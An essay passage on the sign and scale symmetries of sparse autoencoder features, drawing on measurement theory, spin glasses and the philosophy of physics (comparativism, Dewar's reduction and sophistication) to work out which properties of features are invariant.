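An autoencoder with signed coefficients can save space by storing two features that seldom occur together as one feature with opposite signs, even if they are unrelated. So if it puts "man" and "woman" on one line, they might be the ends of a single quantity or two separate features.

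Wieciech and colleagues examined this with their own autoencoder, which also allows negative coefficients. In a blinded audit, judges could rarely name an opposition between the inputs at the two ends of a feature. One feature, for example, had the name "Parent Revolution" at one end and media owned by Rupert Murdoch at the other. Such oppositions were just as rare in the other designs they tested, including among pairs of nearly opposite features in an autoencoder without negative coefficients.

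In interventions on the language model, however, a single signed feature worked like a dial that turns both ways, while a pair of opposed non-negative features did not. So a feature may have two opposite ends in the network's computation even when people can't name the opposition. The models were small, with one and three billion parameters.

Some of the pairs that Sun and colleagues found seem to separate different things in different texts. In one text, the two features of a pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. The researchers strengthened one feature or the other while the model continued a text, then used a second language model to judge which of the two the continuation resembled. For the clearest pairs, the second model gave no definite answer in 2–5% of cases when it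 compared the continuation with examples from the same text, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts.

If this interpretation is right, such a line has two opposite ends within each text, but neither end has a fixed meaning across texts. A sign convention can't give the plus sign a meaning, although it can still make the notation consistent.

I think the two-ended reading is right when the contributions lie on both sides of a sensible baseline and the network responds to them in opposite ways. By this standard, the case of "man" and "woman" is still undecided, because Zhu and colleagues' example shows only that the contributions lie on both sides. The answer also depends partly on the baseline, and for a feature present on about half of all inputs, there may be no good reason to prefer one baseline to another.

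### Left and right

Which hand we call "left" is a convention, and English speakers could swap the words "left" and "right" without changing anything about hands. The swap wouldn't affect whether two hands match. Two left gloves would now be called right gloves, but they still wouldn't make a pair.

We can fix the convention by pointing to something lopsided. Most people's hearts are slightly to the left, and in the 1950s physicists found that some radioactive decays differ from their mirror images, so we could explain to someone far away which hand we call "left". A skewed coefficient lets us fix a feature's sign in the same way. If the coefficient is symmetric, we have to look at relations between features instead.

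Two features have no invariant relative sign, because we can reverse each one separately. Swapping "left" and "right" relabels every glove at once, so it doesn't affect whether two gloves match. Reversing one feature is like relabeling a single glove. If two directions have a cosine of 1/2, reversing one of them changes it to −1/2, so only the absolute value of the cosine is invariant.

Three features do have something further in common. Write c₁₂ for the cosine between directions a₁ and a₂, and so on. Reversing a₁ changes the sign of c₁₂ and c₃₁ and leaves c₂₃ alone. Two changes of sign cancel, so the product

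c₁₂ c₂₃ c₃₁

stays the same. The same holds for a₂ and a₃, since each direction appears in exactly two of the cosines.

Comparing two sets of three directions shows that this product carries information. The first set lies in a plane, with the directions at 120 degrees to one another, such as (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The second set is (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) in three-dimensional space.

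| Directions | c₁₂ | c₂₃ | c₃₁ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a plane | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| In a plane, a₁ reversed | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| In space | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| In space, a₁ reversed | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/8 |

Every cosine is either 1/2 or −1/2, so any pair from one triad matches any pair from the other up to sign. Yet no reversals can turn one triad into the other, because the products of their cosines have different signs. The features therefore differ in a way that matters for recovering coefficients.

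The Gram determinant shows this. For three directions of length one it is

G = 1 + 2c₁₂c₂₃c₃₁ − c₁₂² − c₂₃² − c₃₁²

which equals the squared volume of the slanted box that has the three directions as its edges. If G is zero, the box is flat and the directions are linearly dependent. The squares add up to 3/4 for both triads, so only the triple product can make a difference. In the plane, G = 1 − 1/4 − 3/4 = 0. In space, G = 1 + 1/4 − 3/4 = 1/2.

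The three directions in the plane add up to zero, so we can add the same number to all three coefficients without changing the activation vector. For example, coefficients of 3, 1 and 0 give the same vector as 4, 2 and 1, so we need a further assumption, such as sparsity, to choose between them. For the three directions in space, the activation vector determines all three coefficients. Mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in a dictionary, is a common measure of how easily one can recover coefficients. It is 1/2 for both triads, so it does not reflect this difference.

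A positive product doesn't mean that the directions are independent. Three directions in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees have only positive cosines, but G is zero. To test independence, we need the absolute cosines as well as the triple product. The cosines depend on the choice of inner product, but whether G is zero does not. If the coefficients can't be negative, each direction has a fixed sign, so the sign of every cosine is invariant and we don't need the product.

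### Signed graphs and spin glasses

For larger dictionaries, we can draw a signed graph, with a point for each feature and a line between any two features whose cosine isn't zero. Each line is marked plus or minus to match the sign of the cosine. Reversing a feature changes the mark on every line that meets its point, which is called switching. A closed loop contains either two of those lines or none, so the product of the marks around it stays the same. The triple product corresponds to the shortest loop, a triangle. Longer loops matter when some features are at right angles, because a triple product is zero if any of its cosines is zero.

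A graph is balanced if the product of the marks around every loop is positive, and then we can make all the marks positive by switching. This idea was first used for friendships and enmities, where three mutual friends are balanced and three mutual enemies are not. The triad in space is balanced, but the triad in the plane is not, so at least one of its cosines stays negative however we reverse its directions.

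We can also count the signs that remain after we choose each feature's direction. If no two of the n features are at right angles, all n(n − 1)/2 cosines between them are nonzero, so each has a sign. We can make the n − 1 cosines that involve the first feature positive by reversing other features where needed. The only further reversal that keeps them positive is reversing every feature at once, which changes no cosine, so the signs of the other (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 are fixed. That leaves one sign for three features, three for four and 4,851 for a hundred.

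The same structure appears in spin glasses, disordered magnets in which each atom's spin points up or down. Some pairs of spins have lower energy when they agree and others when they disagree. *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine* (Yoshino, 2023) describes a deep network in these terms. Each neuron is a spin S, equal to 1 or −1, and each weight is a bond J between two spins. Apart from a constant factor, the energy is minus the sum of J S S′ over all bonds, where S and S′ are the spins that a bond connects.

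If we reverse one spin and all its bonds, every term stays the same. Physicists call this a gauge transformation. We can choose separately for each spin whether to reverse it, much as the function α in electromagnetism can vary from point to point. The product of the bonds around a loop is invariant, like the phase factor of a loop in electromagnetism. The resemblance is closer if the coefficients are complex. *A Pseudo-Euclidean Iteration for Optimal Recovery in Noisy ICA* (2015) points out that after fixing the variance of a complex source, we can still multiply it by any number of modulus one, so its phase can turn by any angle instead of only by half a turn.

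In a spin glass, the loop products have physical consequences. Three spins with three bonds of 1 can all agree, which gives an energy of −3. If the bonds are all −1, each pair should disagree, but three spins with two values can't all be different. At least one bond is unsatisfied, and the lowest energy is −1. Physicists call such a loop frustrated, and no choice of signs can remove the frustration.

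The transformation also applies to the neurons in Yoshino's network, each of which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. If we flip the signs of all the weights into a hidden neuron, its output changes sign. If we also flip the signs of the weights out of it, the next layer receives the same sums as before. The labels "active" and "inactive" are therefore interchangeable for such a neuron. This doesn't work for a ReLU neuron, because it treats positive and negative inputs differently.

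## Scale: units and comparisons of strength

A ReLU neuron doesn't allow a change of sign, but it does allow a change of scale. If we double its input, its output doubles too (or stays at zero), and the same goes for any other positive factor. An ordinary sparse autoencoder computes its coefficients with ReLU. We can therefore multiply one feature's direction by a positive number t, and divide both its encoder vector and the constant that the encoder adds by t. All the feature's coefficients shrink by the factor t, and

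(t aᵢ)(sᵢ(x)/t) = aᵢsᵢ(x)

so the feature makes the same contribution to every reconstruction as before. A coefficient without its direction is like a length without its unit, and psychologists worked out long ago what we can and can't do with such numbers.

### Four kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether sensations such as loudness can be measured. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. One of them thought that a law relating sensations to stimuli would be meaningless until somebody explained what it means to add two sensations. The psychologist Stevens (1946), whose loudness scale the committee had examined, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far we can change the numbers while they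 still serve their purpose.

| Scale | Example | Permissible change | A statement that stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Football players' numbers | Any relabelling that keeps different players' numbers different | "These are two different players" |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that preserves the order | "Diamond is harder than quartz" |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | "It warmed up twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday" |
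| Ratio | Length in metres | Multiplying by a positive number | "The table is twice as long as the desk" |

Measurement theorists call a statement meaningful if its truth doesn't depend on which permissible scale we use. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test on everyday temperature scales. It seems true if the temperatures are 20 and 10 degrees Celsius, but in Fahrenheit they are 68 and 50.

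Stevens applied the same test to statistics. If we change the numbers in a ranking but keep their order, the middle item stays in the middle, but an item at the average may not stay at the average. Strictly, then, psychologists shouldn't average ordinal data, though Stevens admitted that they often get useful results by doing so. He later added a fifth type of scale, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes as having a natural unit. Counts are an example, since we can't change the number of eggs in a box by choosing a different unit.

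In a dictionary, a feature's column number is nominal, and the number of features active on an input is a count. A single feature's coefficients form a ratio scale if their zero is not arbitrary.

That condition matters because we can also add a constant to a feature's coefficients and adjust the baseline b to compensate. Adding 1 to coefficients of 1 and 2 gives 2 and 3, so the second is no longer twice the first. Stevens calls being able to add a constant "proof positive" that a scale isn't a ratio scale. We have good reason to treat a sparse feature's zero as real, because its coefficient is exactly zero on most inputs and any shift would make it active on nearly all of them. But in independent component analysis, zero is usually just the average.

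### Comparing one feature with another

Suppose feature 3 has a coefficient of 4 on one sentence and 2 on another. If we double the length of its direction, the coefficients become 2 and 1. The feature is still twice as active on the first sentence as on the second, so this comparison is meaningful.

We can't tell which of two features is more active by comparing their coefficients, because each coefficient depends on the length we choose for that feature's direction. Suppose that on the first sentence feature 3 has a coefficient of 4 and feature 8 has a coefficient of 3. If we halve the length of feature 8's direction, its coefficient becomes 6, which is larger than feature 3's, even though the activations haven't changed. This is like comparing a 4-metre plank with a 3-kilogram bag, where the larger number depends on whether we weigh the bag in kilograms or grams.

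Some comparisons between features pass the test. Stevens lists the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average, among the statistics suitable for ratio scales. Rescaling a feature multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so we can meaningfully compare how much features 3 and 8 vary relative to their own averages. We can also compare each coefficient with the largest one on record for the same feature. If the records are 5 for feature 3 and 3 for feature 8, then on the first sentence feature 3 is at 80% of its maximum and feature 8 is at 100%. We can use these percentages to judge how unusual each activation is, though a single extreme text could change them.

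We can find which feature contributes more to the activation vector by multiplying each coefficient by the length of its direction. Suppose feature 3 has direction (1,0) and feature 8 has direction (0,2). On the first sentence, their coefficients are 4 and 3, so their contributions are (4,0) and (0,6), with lengths 4 and 6. Feature 8 contributes more, despite its smaller coefficient. If we shorten its direction to (0,1), its coefficient rises to 6 and its contribution still has length 6.

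Comparing two features by the lengths of their contributions assumes that we know how to compare lengths in different directions. If we record the second entry of every activation vector in units three times as large, (0,6) becomes (0,2), and feature 3 now contributes more. We don't need this assumption to compare one feature's contributions to two sentences. Feature 3 contributes (4,0) to one sentence and (2,0) to the other, and the first vector is twice the second however we measure length.

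Euclidean length is a natural choice, since the squared error that autoencoders minimise is based on it. But later layers may respond much more to some directions than to others, and Euclidean length does not reflect that difference.

### Absolute and comparative mass

Philosophers disagree about whether a quantity such as mass involves anything beyond ratios. Absolutists think each body has an intrinsic amount of mass and the ratios between bodies follow from these amounts. Comparativists think the basic facts are relations, such as being twice as massive as something else. In *How to Be a Relationalist*, Dasgupta (2020) defends comparativism and treats "kilogram" as a way to keep track of ratios. We can assign the first body any number, but if we call it 2 kilograms, we have to call a body twice as massive 4 kilograms.

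The case for comparativism resembles the argument against absolute velocity. Tricard (2025), in *The squared mass-ratios puzzle for Comparativism*, distinguishes a passive rescaling, which only changes the unit, from an active one, which would change the masses themselves. If every mass in the universe doubled and we doubled the unit too, our records would stay the same. Comparativists conclude that the doubled universe is not a different one. Tricard, an absolutist, calls the principle behind this step the "Comparativist Razor".

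Baker's objection is that doubling every mass would have visible effects. To escape from a planet of mass M and radius r, a rocket needs a speed of

√(2GM/r)

where G is the constant that gives the strength of gravity. For the Earth this is about 11.2 kilometres per second, so a rocket that leaves at 12 gets away (ignoring the air). If all masses were twice as large, it would need about 15.8 and would fall back. The mass ratios are the same in both cases, yet the rocket's future is different. Martens (2021), in *The (un)detectability of absolute Newtonian masses*, develops this argument and concludes that absolute masses are detectable in a weak sense.

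Dasgupta accepts that laws stated only in mass ratios don't determine whether the rocket escapes, but he considers this a virtue of such laws. He thinks we can still use kilograms to distinguish the two cases and predict each outcome, as long as we don't take kilograms to describe anything fundamental. Jalloh (2022), in *The Π-Theorem as a Guide to Quantity Symmetries*, instead considers only transformations that preserve all the dimensionless quantities, which are numbers that don't depend on any unit. The rocket escapes if 2GM/(rv²) is less than 1, where v is its speed. Doubling the masses doubles this number unless we also halve G, which leaves it unchanged.

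Absolutists also argue from how mass ratios combine, without appealing to motion. If one body is twice as massive as a second, and the second is three times as massive as a third, then the first is six times as massive as the third. This follows if each body has an amount of mass, but a comparativist seems to need a separate law to explain it. *Comparativist theories or conspiracy theories?* (Jacobs 2024) argues that without absolute quantities, it would be a "cosmic conspiracy" that the world looks as if they existed.

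Tricard adds that the multiplication rule doesn't even determine the ratios. If we square 2, 3 and 6, we get 4, 9 and 36, and 4 × 9 = 36 just as 2 × 3 = 6. The razor would then imply that a universe with squared mass ratios is the same as ours, although its bodies would move differently. To rule this out, we need facts about addition, such as two bodies together balancing a third. Tricard argues that comparativists can't get these facts without assuming absolute masses.

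Whether comparativism fits features depends on whether we ask about their coefficients or their contributions. We can write the contribution (6,0) as 3 times (2,0) or as 6 times (1,0), just as we can write the same mass as 3 kilograms or 3,000 grams. The direction acts as the unit, the coefficient is the number in front of it, and the contribution corresponds to the mass itself. Comparativism fits the coefficients well because, apart from whether a coefficient is zero, we can learn from its size only how it compares with the same feature's coefficients on other inputs.

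Contributions fit absolutism better. Suppose we double a feature's coefficient on every input and leave its direction alone. This is an active rescaling, and although all the ratios stay the same, the contribution (6,0) becomes (12,0) and the activation vector changes. We don't have to infer this amount from anything like a rocket's flight, because anyone with the dictionary can calculate it. (It is still relative to the units of the layer, which we can change by rescaling the network's weights.)

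The other two arguments about mass are not a problem for feature strengths. The ratios obey the multiplication rule because they are ratios between vectors along one line. They also can't be replaced by their squares, because squares don't add the way the contributions do. If a feature has strengths 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs, its third contribution is the sum of the first two, but 9 is not the sum of 1 and 4.

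The coefficients are even less comparable because each feature also has its own unit. By contrast, all bodies share one unit of mass, so the ratio of any two bodies' masses is meaningful. Comparing the coefficients of two features is more like comparing a mass with an electric charge.

### Why training fixes the length of directions

Many autoencoders use an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Longer directions allow smaller coefficients, which lowers the penalty, so there is no best dictionary unless something limits the directions' lengths.

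Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, call this a "scaling ambiguity". It arises because the penalty is used as a substitute for the number of active features, which is what we want to minimise. Rescaling doesn't change that number, since half of a non-zero coefficient is still not zero. But the number changes in jumps, so it gives training no gradient to follow.

The most common remedy is to fix every direction at length one. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies autoencoders to networks that solve physical equations, resets the lengths after each training step. Otherwise, training would spread the scale arbitrarily over the encoder, the directions and the coefficients. Fixing the length is a form of gauge fixing. A length of two would work equally well if we also doubled λ.

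Physicists get the same predictions in every gauge, but here the choice of gauge can affect the result, because the L1 penalty isn't invariant. Suppose we fixed the direction for French at length 1 and the one for legal text at length 10. The legal feature would incur only a tenth of the penalty for a contribution of the same length, so training would favour it. If all directions have length 1, the penalty is proportional to the total length of the contributions, which is invariant. Templeton and colleagues' penalty multiplies each coefficient by the length of its direction. It equals this total whatever the lengths are, so it doesn't require us to fix a gauge.

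Another remedy that Lu and colleagues discuss is to add a second penalty on the squared weights of the decoder. This also stops the directions from growing forever, but it has side effects that we can calculate. Suppose a feature's contribution has average length M and its direction has length ℓ, so its average coefficient is M/ℓ. The two penalties add up to

λ₁M/ℓ + λ₂ℓ²

which is smallest when ℓ³ = λ₁M/(2λ₂). If one feature contributes eight times as much as another on average, its direction will be twice as long and its average coefficient only four times as large. Anyone who compared the coefficients would underestimate the difference. The larger feature's total penalty is also only four times as large, whereas with directions of length one it would be eight times as large. So this method changes what the autoencoder is trying to achieve, as well as choosing a scale.

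Combining the two remedies can also be confusing, because the same penalty strength can have a different effect once the decoder directions are fixed at length one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) points out that the squared decoder weights then add up to a constant. A penalty on both encoder and decoder weights therefore affects only the encoder.

TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, so their loss does not favor smaller coefficients. However, they compare coefficients across features and keep the k largest, so rescaling a single feature can change which features they keep. Only rescaling all features by the same factor is sure to preserve the selection. If every feature direction has length one, they keep the features that contribute the longest vectors to the reconstruction.

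Fixing the lengths doesn't remove all the effects of an L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, also fix the lengths at one, but they point out that the penalty still pulls the coefficients below their correct values. They call this shrinkage. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), gives an example with one feature whose correct coefficient is 1. If λ is 1, the loss for a coefficient s is

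(1 − s)² + s

which is smallest at s = 1/2. In the same way, a correct coefficient of 2 becomes 1.5, because in this simple case the penalty subtracts λ/2 from each. The second coefficient was twice the first and is now three times as large. A change of units could never do this, so shrinkage distorts even the comparisons that pass Stevens's test.

In the gated autoencoder, one part of the encoder determines which features are active, another estimates how strong they are, and the penalty applies only to the first. Its reconstructions had about the right length on average, while those of ordinary autoencoders were systematically too short. Multiplying the shrunken coefficients by a correction factor isn't always enough, because the penalty may also have led training to worse directions.

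### The units of steering strength

Researchers often test a feature by steering, which means changing the activation vector while the model is running and observing how its output changes. A common method is to replace x by

x + αaᵢ

where α is the steering strength. If aᵢ has length one, a strength of 5 moves the activation vector by a distance of 5. If another dictionary contains the same feature with a direction twice as long, the same strength moves it by 10. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly warn that one unit of a coefficient may not be an equal intervention in two dictionaries.

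Their survey includes a comparison of two methods for making a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Directions computed straight from the activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while features from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. Both methods used a strength of 5, but they changed the activations by the same amount only if their vectors had the same length. The methods also worked on different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the autoencoder.

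Some steering instructions don't depend on units. Setting a feature's coefficient to zero removes the feature's contribution, and doubling the coefficient doubles the contribution, whatever the length of the feature's direction. Raising the coefficient to ten times its largest recorded value also has the same effect in any units, for anyone with the same records. But the effect of raising the coefficient by 5 depends on the length of the direction.

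Researchers who use a fixed strength can solve the problem by reporting the distance α‖aᵢ‖ instead of α. To compare layers, they also need to know the typical length of the activation vectors, since a shift of length 10 is large in a layer where the typical length is 20 and small in one where it is 500.

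## The properties of a feature that stay the same

Only some steering instructions depend on the length we choose for a feature's direction. We can also ask whether a given property of a feature, such as how skewed its coefficients are or which inputs they are zero on, depends on our choice of order, signs and scales.

### Invariant, equivariant and variant

A transformation in the residual group multiplies a feature's direction by a number d and divides its coefficients by d. This number can differ between features, but not between inputs.

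Almost nothing about "feature 7" is invariant if the name means whatever is in column 7, because reordering can put a different feature there. In the table, we therefore follow each feature to its new column. Equivariant properties also change, but we call a property "variant" only if we can't work out its new value from the old value and the transformation.

| Property | What the transformation does to it | Kind |
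|---|---|---|
| Column number (index) | Replaces it with the new column's number | Equivariant |
| Sign of the coefficient on an input | Reverses it if d is negative | Equivariant |
| Length of the direction | Multiplies it by the absolute value of d | Equivariant |
| Skewness of the coefficients | Reverses its sign if d is negative | Equivariant |
| Ordered list of all contributions | Reorders the entries | Equivariant |
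| Which of two features has the larger coefficient | Can reverse the answer | Variant |
| Line that the direction spans | Nothing | Invariant |
| Inputs on which the coefficient is zero | Nothing | Invariant |
| Ratio of the feature's coefficients on two inputs | Nothing | Invariant |
| Kurtosis of the coefficients | Nothing | Invariant |
| Absolute value of the skewness | Nothing | Invariant |
| Mutual information with another feature | Nothing | Invariant |
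| Contribution to each activation vector | Nothing | Invariant |
| Effect of deleting the feature | Nothing | Invariant |

Skewness is the average cube of the coefficient's distance from its mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of that distance, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is high when a coefficient is usually close to its mean and occasionally far away. The divisions cancel any change of scale. For example, a feature with coefficient 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a skewness of 2.67 and a kurtosis of 8.11. Multiplying its direction by −2 changes the coefficient on those inputs to −1/2 and the skewness to −2.67, but the kurtosis is still 8.11.

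Mutual information measures how much we learn about one feature's coefficient from knowing another's, and it does not depend on the units in which we record them. If a mention of the Louvre makes a mention of Paris more likely, it does so whatever units we use. Mutual information is an invariant of a pair of features, as is the absolute cosine between their directions. For three features, the product of their three pairwise cosines is also invariant.

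To delete a feature, we subtract its contribution from the activation vector. Since the contribution is invariant, the remaining vector and everything the network computes from it are also invariant.

Which properties stay the same depends on the residual group. If we could also add a constant to a feature's coefficients and adjust the baseline b to compensate, the ratios, the inputs with a coefficient of zero, the contribution and the effect of deletion would all change. The line, the kurtosis, the absolute skewness and the mutual information would stay the same, and so would the *difference* between the feature's contributions to two inputs. A change of coordinates in activation space, however, would change the lines and the contributions.

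### Contributions as a complete invariant

Dewar (2019), in *Sophistication about Symmetries*, calls a set of invariant quantities complete if a symmetry connects any two descriptions that agree on all of them. Most of the invariants in the table are incomplete by this standard, even together. If we double a feature's coefficient on every input and keep its direction fixed, this active rescaling preserves the line, the zeros, the ratios, the kurtosis, the absolute skewness and the mutual information. But it changes the activation vector, which no transformation in the residual group can do.

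The contributions alone form a complete set of invariants. A feature's contribution now means the function that assigns the vector aᵢsᵢ(x) to each input x. We collect these functions without ordering them, and we count duplicates separately.

To prove that the collection is complete, take one description with directions aᵢ and coefficients sᵢ(x), and another with directions bⱼ and coefficients rⱼ(x). Assume that no direction is zero, that no coefficient is zero on every input, and that the two descriptions have the same collection of contributions. We can then pair the features one to one so that, for each pair,

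bⱼrⱼ(x) = aᵢsᵢ(x) for every input

Choose an input x₀ on which sᵢ is not zero. The right-hand side is then a non-zero vector, so rⱼ(x₀) cannot be zero either, and we can divide by it:

bⱼ = d aᵢ, where d = sᵢ(x₀)/rⱼ(x₀)

The two directions are therefore parallel. Putting d aᵢ in place of bⱼ in the first equation gives d aᵢrⱼ(x) = aᵢsᵢ(x). Since aᵢ is not zero, it follows that

rⱼ(x) = sᵢ(x)/d for every input

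with the same d each time. The pairing gives a permutation matrix P, and the factors d give a diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal. Together they turn one description into the other:

B = APD and r = D⁻¹Pᵀs

This is a transformation in the residual group. Conversely, every transformation in the group preserves the contributions, because (d a)(s/d) = as. So two descriptions have the same collection of contributions exactly when a transformation in the residual group takes one to the other.

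We can check this on the example with two features. The original description has directions (2,0) and (1,1), with coefficients 3 and −1. The transformed one has directions (−1,−1) and (1,0), with coefficients 1 and 6. Both give the contributions (6,0) and (−1,−1). Pairing the features that contribute (6,0) gives d = 3/6 = 1/2, and (1,0) is half of (2,0). Pairing the other two gives d = −1/1 = −1, and (−1,−1) is minus (1,1). This recovers the factors and the reversed order that we used to construct the transformed description. The description with directions (1,0) and (0,1) and coefficients 5 and −1 has the same total, (5,−1), but its contributions are (5,0) and (0,−1), so no transformation in the group leads to it.

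The proof doesn't require independent coefficients or a square dictionary, so it also covers autoencoders with many more features than dimensions. If neither description allows negative coefficients, d must be positive. If both also require every direction to have length one, d must be 1, and only the order of the features can differ.

The assumption about coefficients excludes dead features, which are never active. A dead feature contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so its direction could be anything, and we can remove it from the dictionary without affecting the results. Chen and colleagues adjust the constants in their encoder during training partly to avoid such features.

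Each contribution must also cover all inputs. Suppose two features lie on the same line, and we know only that their contributions are (1,0) and (2,0) on each of two inputs. We can't tell whether each feature contributed the same vector both times or the two swapped. This problem doesn't arise if no two directions are parallel, because the line on which a non-zero contribution lies then identifies its feature.

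The result says nothing about how to find the contributions, which still takes an assumption such as independence or sparsity.

### Reduction

When philosophers of physics conclude that a symmetry reveals surplus structure, they usually want a new theory without that structure. Dewar calls this strategy reduction. We find some invariants, write a theory in terms of them, and show that the new theory captures everything in the old one that the symmetry preserves.

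His simplest example is a theory of gloves. It has two properties, L and R, and its only requirement is that every glove has exactly one of them. Exchanging L and R is a symmetry. The reduced theory has a single relation, matching, which holds between two gloves of the same handedness. Its laws are that every glove matches itself, that matching is mutual, that two gloves match if both match a third, and that two gloves match if neither matches a third. The last law ensures that there are at most two kinds of glove.

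A reduced theory has to satisfy what Dewar calls the Goldilocks conditions. Every situation that the old theory allows must correspond to one that the new theory allows, and vice versa. Including more invariants makes it easier to get a complete set but harder to write down laws for them. In electromagnetism, the field strengths that Heaviside and Hertz used are complete for a region without holes, but not for the ring around the coil. The phase factors of all loops are complete for both, but Dewar considers it an open question whether anyone can write down equations for them that have exactly the right solutions.

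For features, we can write the reduced theory down. It assigns to each input an activation vector that is the sum of n contributions:

x = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + cₙ(x)

The numbering is only for convenience. The new theory still allows too much, because a contribution could be (1,0) on one input and (0,1) on another, which no single direction could produce. We therefore add a law that each contribution stays on one line through the origin. We can then choose any non-zero vector on that line as the direction, which fixes the coefficients, so every situation in the new theory comes from one in the old. Each contribution belongs to a single feature and has a value on each input, so the new theory has no failure of separability like the one that made phase factors unattractive.

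The usual assumptions about coefficients can also be stated in terms of contributions. The coefficients are independent if and only if the contributions are. A description is sparse if few contributions are non-zero. Non-negative coefficients correspond to contributions that stay on one side of the origin. Two researchers who had chosen different orders, signs and scales would write identical reports in these terms.

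Dewar's second worry is that a reduced theory explains less. In the original theory of gloves, if one glove matches another, the second also matches the first, because matching means having the same handedness. The reduced theory has to assume this as a law. Similarly, the electric field adds up to zero along the steps of a closed loop. A theory with a potential can explain this, because the potential is the same at the end of the loop as at the start, but a theory with only the field has to assume it. Dewar admits that how much this matters is partly a question of taste.

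For features, the corresponding loss is the explanation of the law that a feature's contributions stay on one line. In the original description, they do so because each is a multiple of the same vector, whereas the reduced theory has to assume the law. But the original description already assumed that each feature has a fixed direction, which is the main claim of the linear representation hypothesis. The reduced theory makes the same claim about contributions, so little explanation seems to be lost.

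The practical disadvantage is larger, because contributions take much more space to store. Suppose activation vectors have 768 entries, a dictionary has 4,096 features, and 40 of them are active on each of a million tokens. Listing every non-zero contribution takes about 31 billion numbers. Listing the directions once and the active coefficients separately takes about 43 million, plus a record of which features are active. To save this space, we have to choose a vector on each line, which means using directions and coefficients again.

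### Sophistication

Dewar's alternative, which he calls sophistication, keeps the old variables but treats descriptions connected by a symmetry as isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure. In his sophisticated theory of gloves, every situation still has two classes of gloves, but nothing determines which class the word "left" refers to. "These two gloves match" therefore still has a definite truth value, but "This glove is left-handed" does not.

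Researchers can therefore keep using directions and coefficients to describe features, as long as they treat only the statements that measurement theorists would call meaningful as being about the network. But the notation doesn't mark which statements those are. In *What is the value in an intrinsic formalism?*, March bases the special value of an intrinsic formalism on the distinction between meaningful and meaningless expressions in an extrinsic one.

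Sophistication also lets us treat strength as a real quantity without supposing that any one number is its true value. Jacobs (2021), in *Invariance or equivalence*, points out that philosophers often conflate the principle that symmetry-related models represent the same situation with the principle that quantities which vary under a symmetry aren't real. The second follows from the first only if a given value represents the same physical magnitude in every model. In his example, two particles are at positions 1 and 2 in one model and at 2 and 3 in another, where everything has shifted by one. If both models represent the same situation, the value 2 represents the second particle's location in the first model and the first particle's location in the other. One can accept that the models represent the same situation and still hold that locations are real.

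The coefficients 3 and 6 in the two-feature example can work in the same way. They represent the same strength in two descriptions, and a coefficient of 6 in the original description would represent twice that strength. The person in the earlier comparison who insisted that either 3 or 6 must be the true strength assumed that a number means the same thing in every description.

### Honest toil

Dewar describes two ways to make a theory sophisticated. In the external method, we keep the old models and declare that the symmetries count as isomorphisms. In the internal method, we look for new mathematical objects whose structure the symmetries preserve. He compares these to two ways of defining a vector space. We can start with lists of numbers and declare that all invertible linear maps count as isomorphisms, or start with a set of objects and say how to add them and multiply them by numbers.

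Martens and Read (2020), in *Sophistry about symmetries?*, accept the internal method but compare the external one to what Bertrand Russell called "theft over honest toil". If two models aren't isomorphic, declaring them isomorphic looks like a contradiction, and it leaves unclear what the world is like if both are right. They also argue that none of Dewar's examples supports the external method, because each either uses a reformulated theory or doesn't need one. Dewar's two laws about gloves would hold equally well if L meant "leopard" and R meant "rhinoceros", yet a world with six leopards and one rhinoceros differs from one with six rhinoceroses and one leopard. The exchange is harmless for gloves because of something we know about gloves beyond the two laws.

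One reply, from *Why gauge?* (2022), is that it is hard to stop anyone from presenting an external method as an internal one, since they can define the structure as whatever the symmetries leave invariant. Martens and Read would say that such a definition is still uninformative. *Symmetries as Isomorphisms* (2024) treats the two methods as complementary. *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* defends the external method as similar to ordinary mathematical practice, in which mathematicians define a kind of object and then specify the maps that preserve the intended structure.

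We can also construct an internal version for features. Dewar's internal version of electrostatics puts the values of the potential on a line that has distances but no marked zero. Coefficients need a line with a zero, but with no marked 1 and no preferred side. We give each feature its own line of possible strengths, and treat the lines as an unordered set. Each strength corresponds to a vector in activation space, and twice the strength corresponds to twice the vector. On every input, the feature has one of these strengths. To turn strengths into numbers, we pick one and call it 1, and its vector becomes the feature's direction. If we instead pick a strength d times as large, the direction is multiplied by d and every coefficient is divided by d. A negative d picks a strength on the other side of zero, which reverses the direction and changes the sign of the coefficients.

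This construction answers the objection about obscurity by specifying what all the descriptions in an orbit have in common. It should also satisfy philosophers who refuse to call two models equivalent until someone has explained what they share. Jacobs (2022), in *Invariance, Intrinsicality and Perspicuity*, distinguishes two versions of this demand. The first requires a clear account of what the models share, and the stricter second version also requires a clear formalism. The lines of strengths and the unordered contributions both seem to meet the stricter version.

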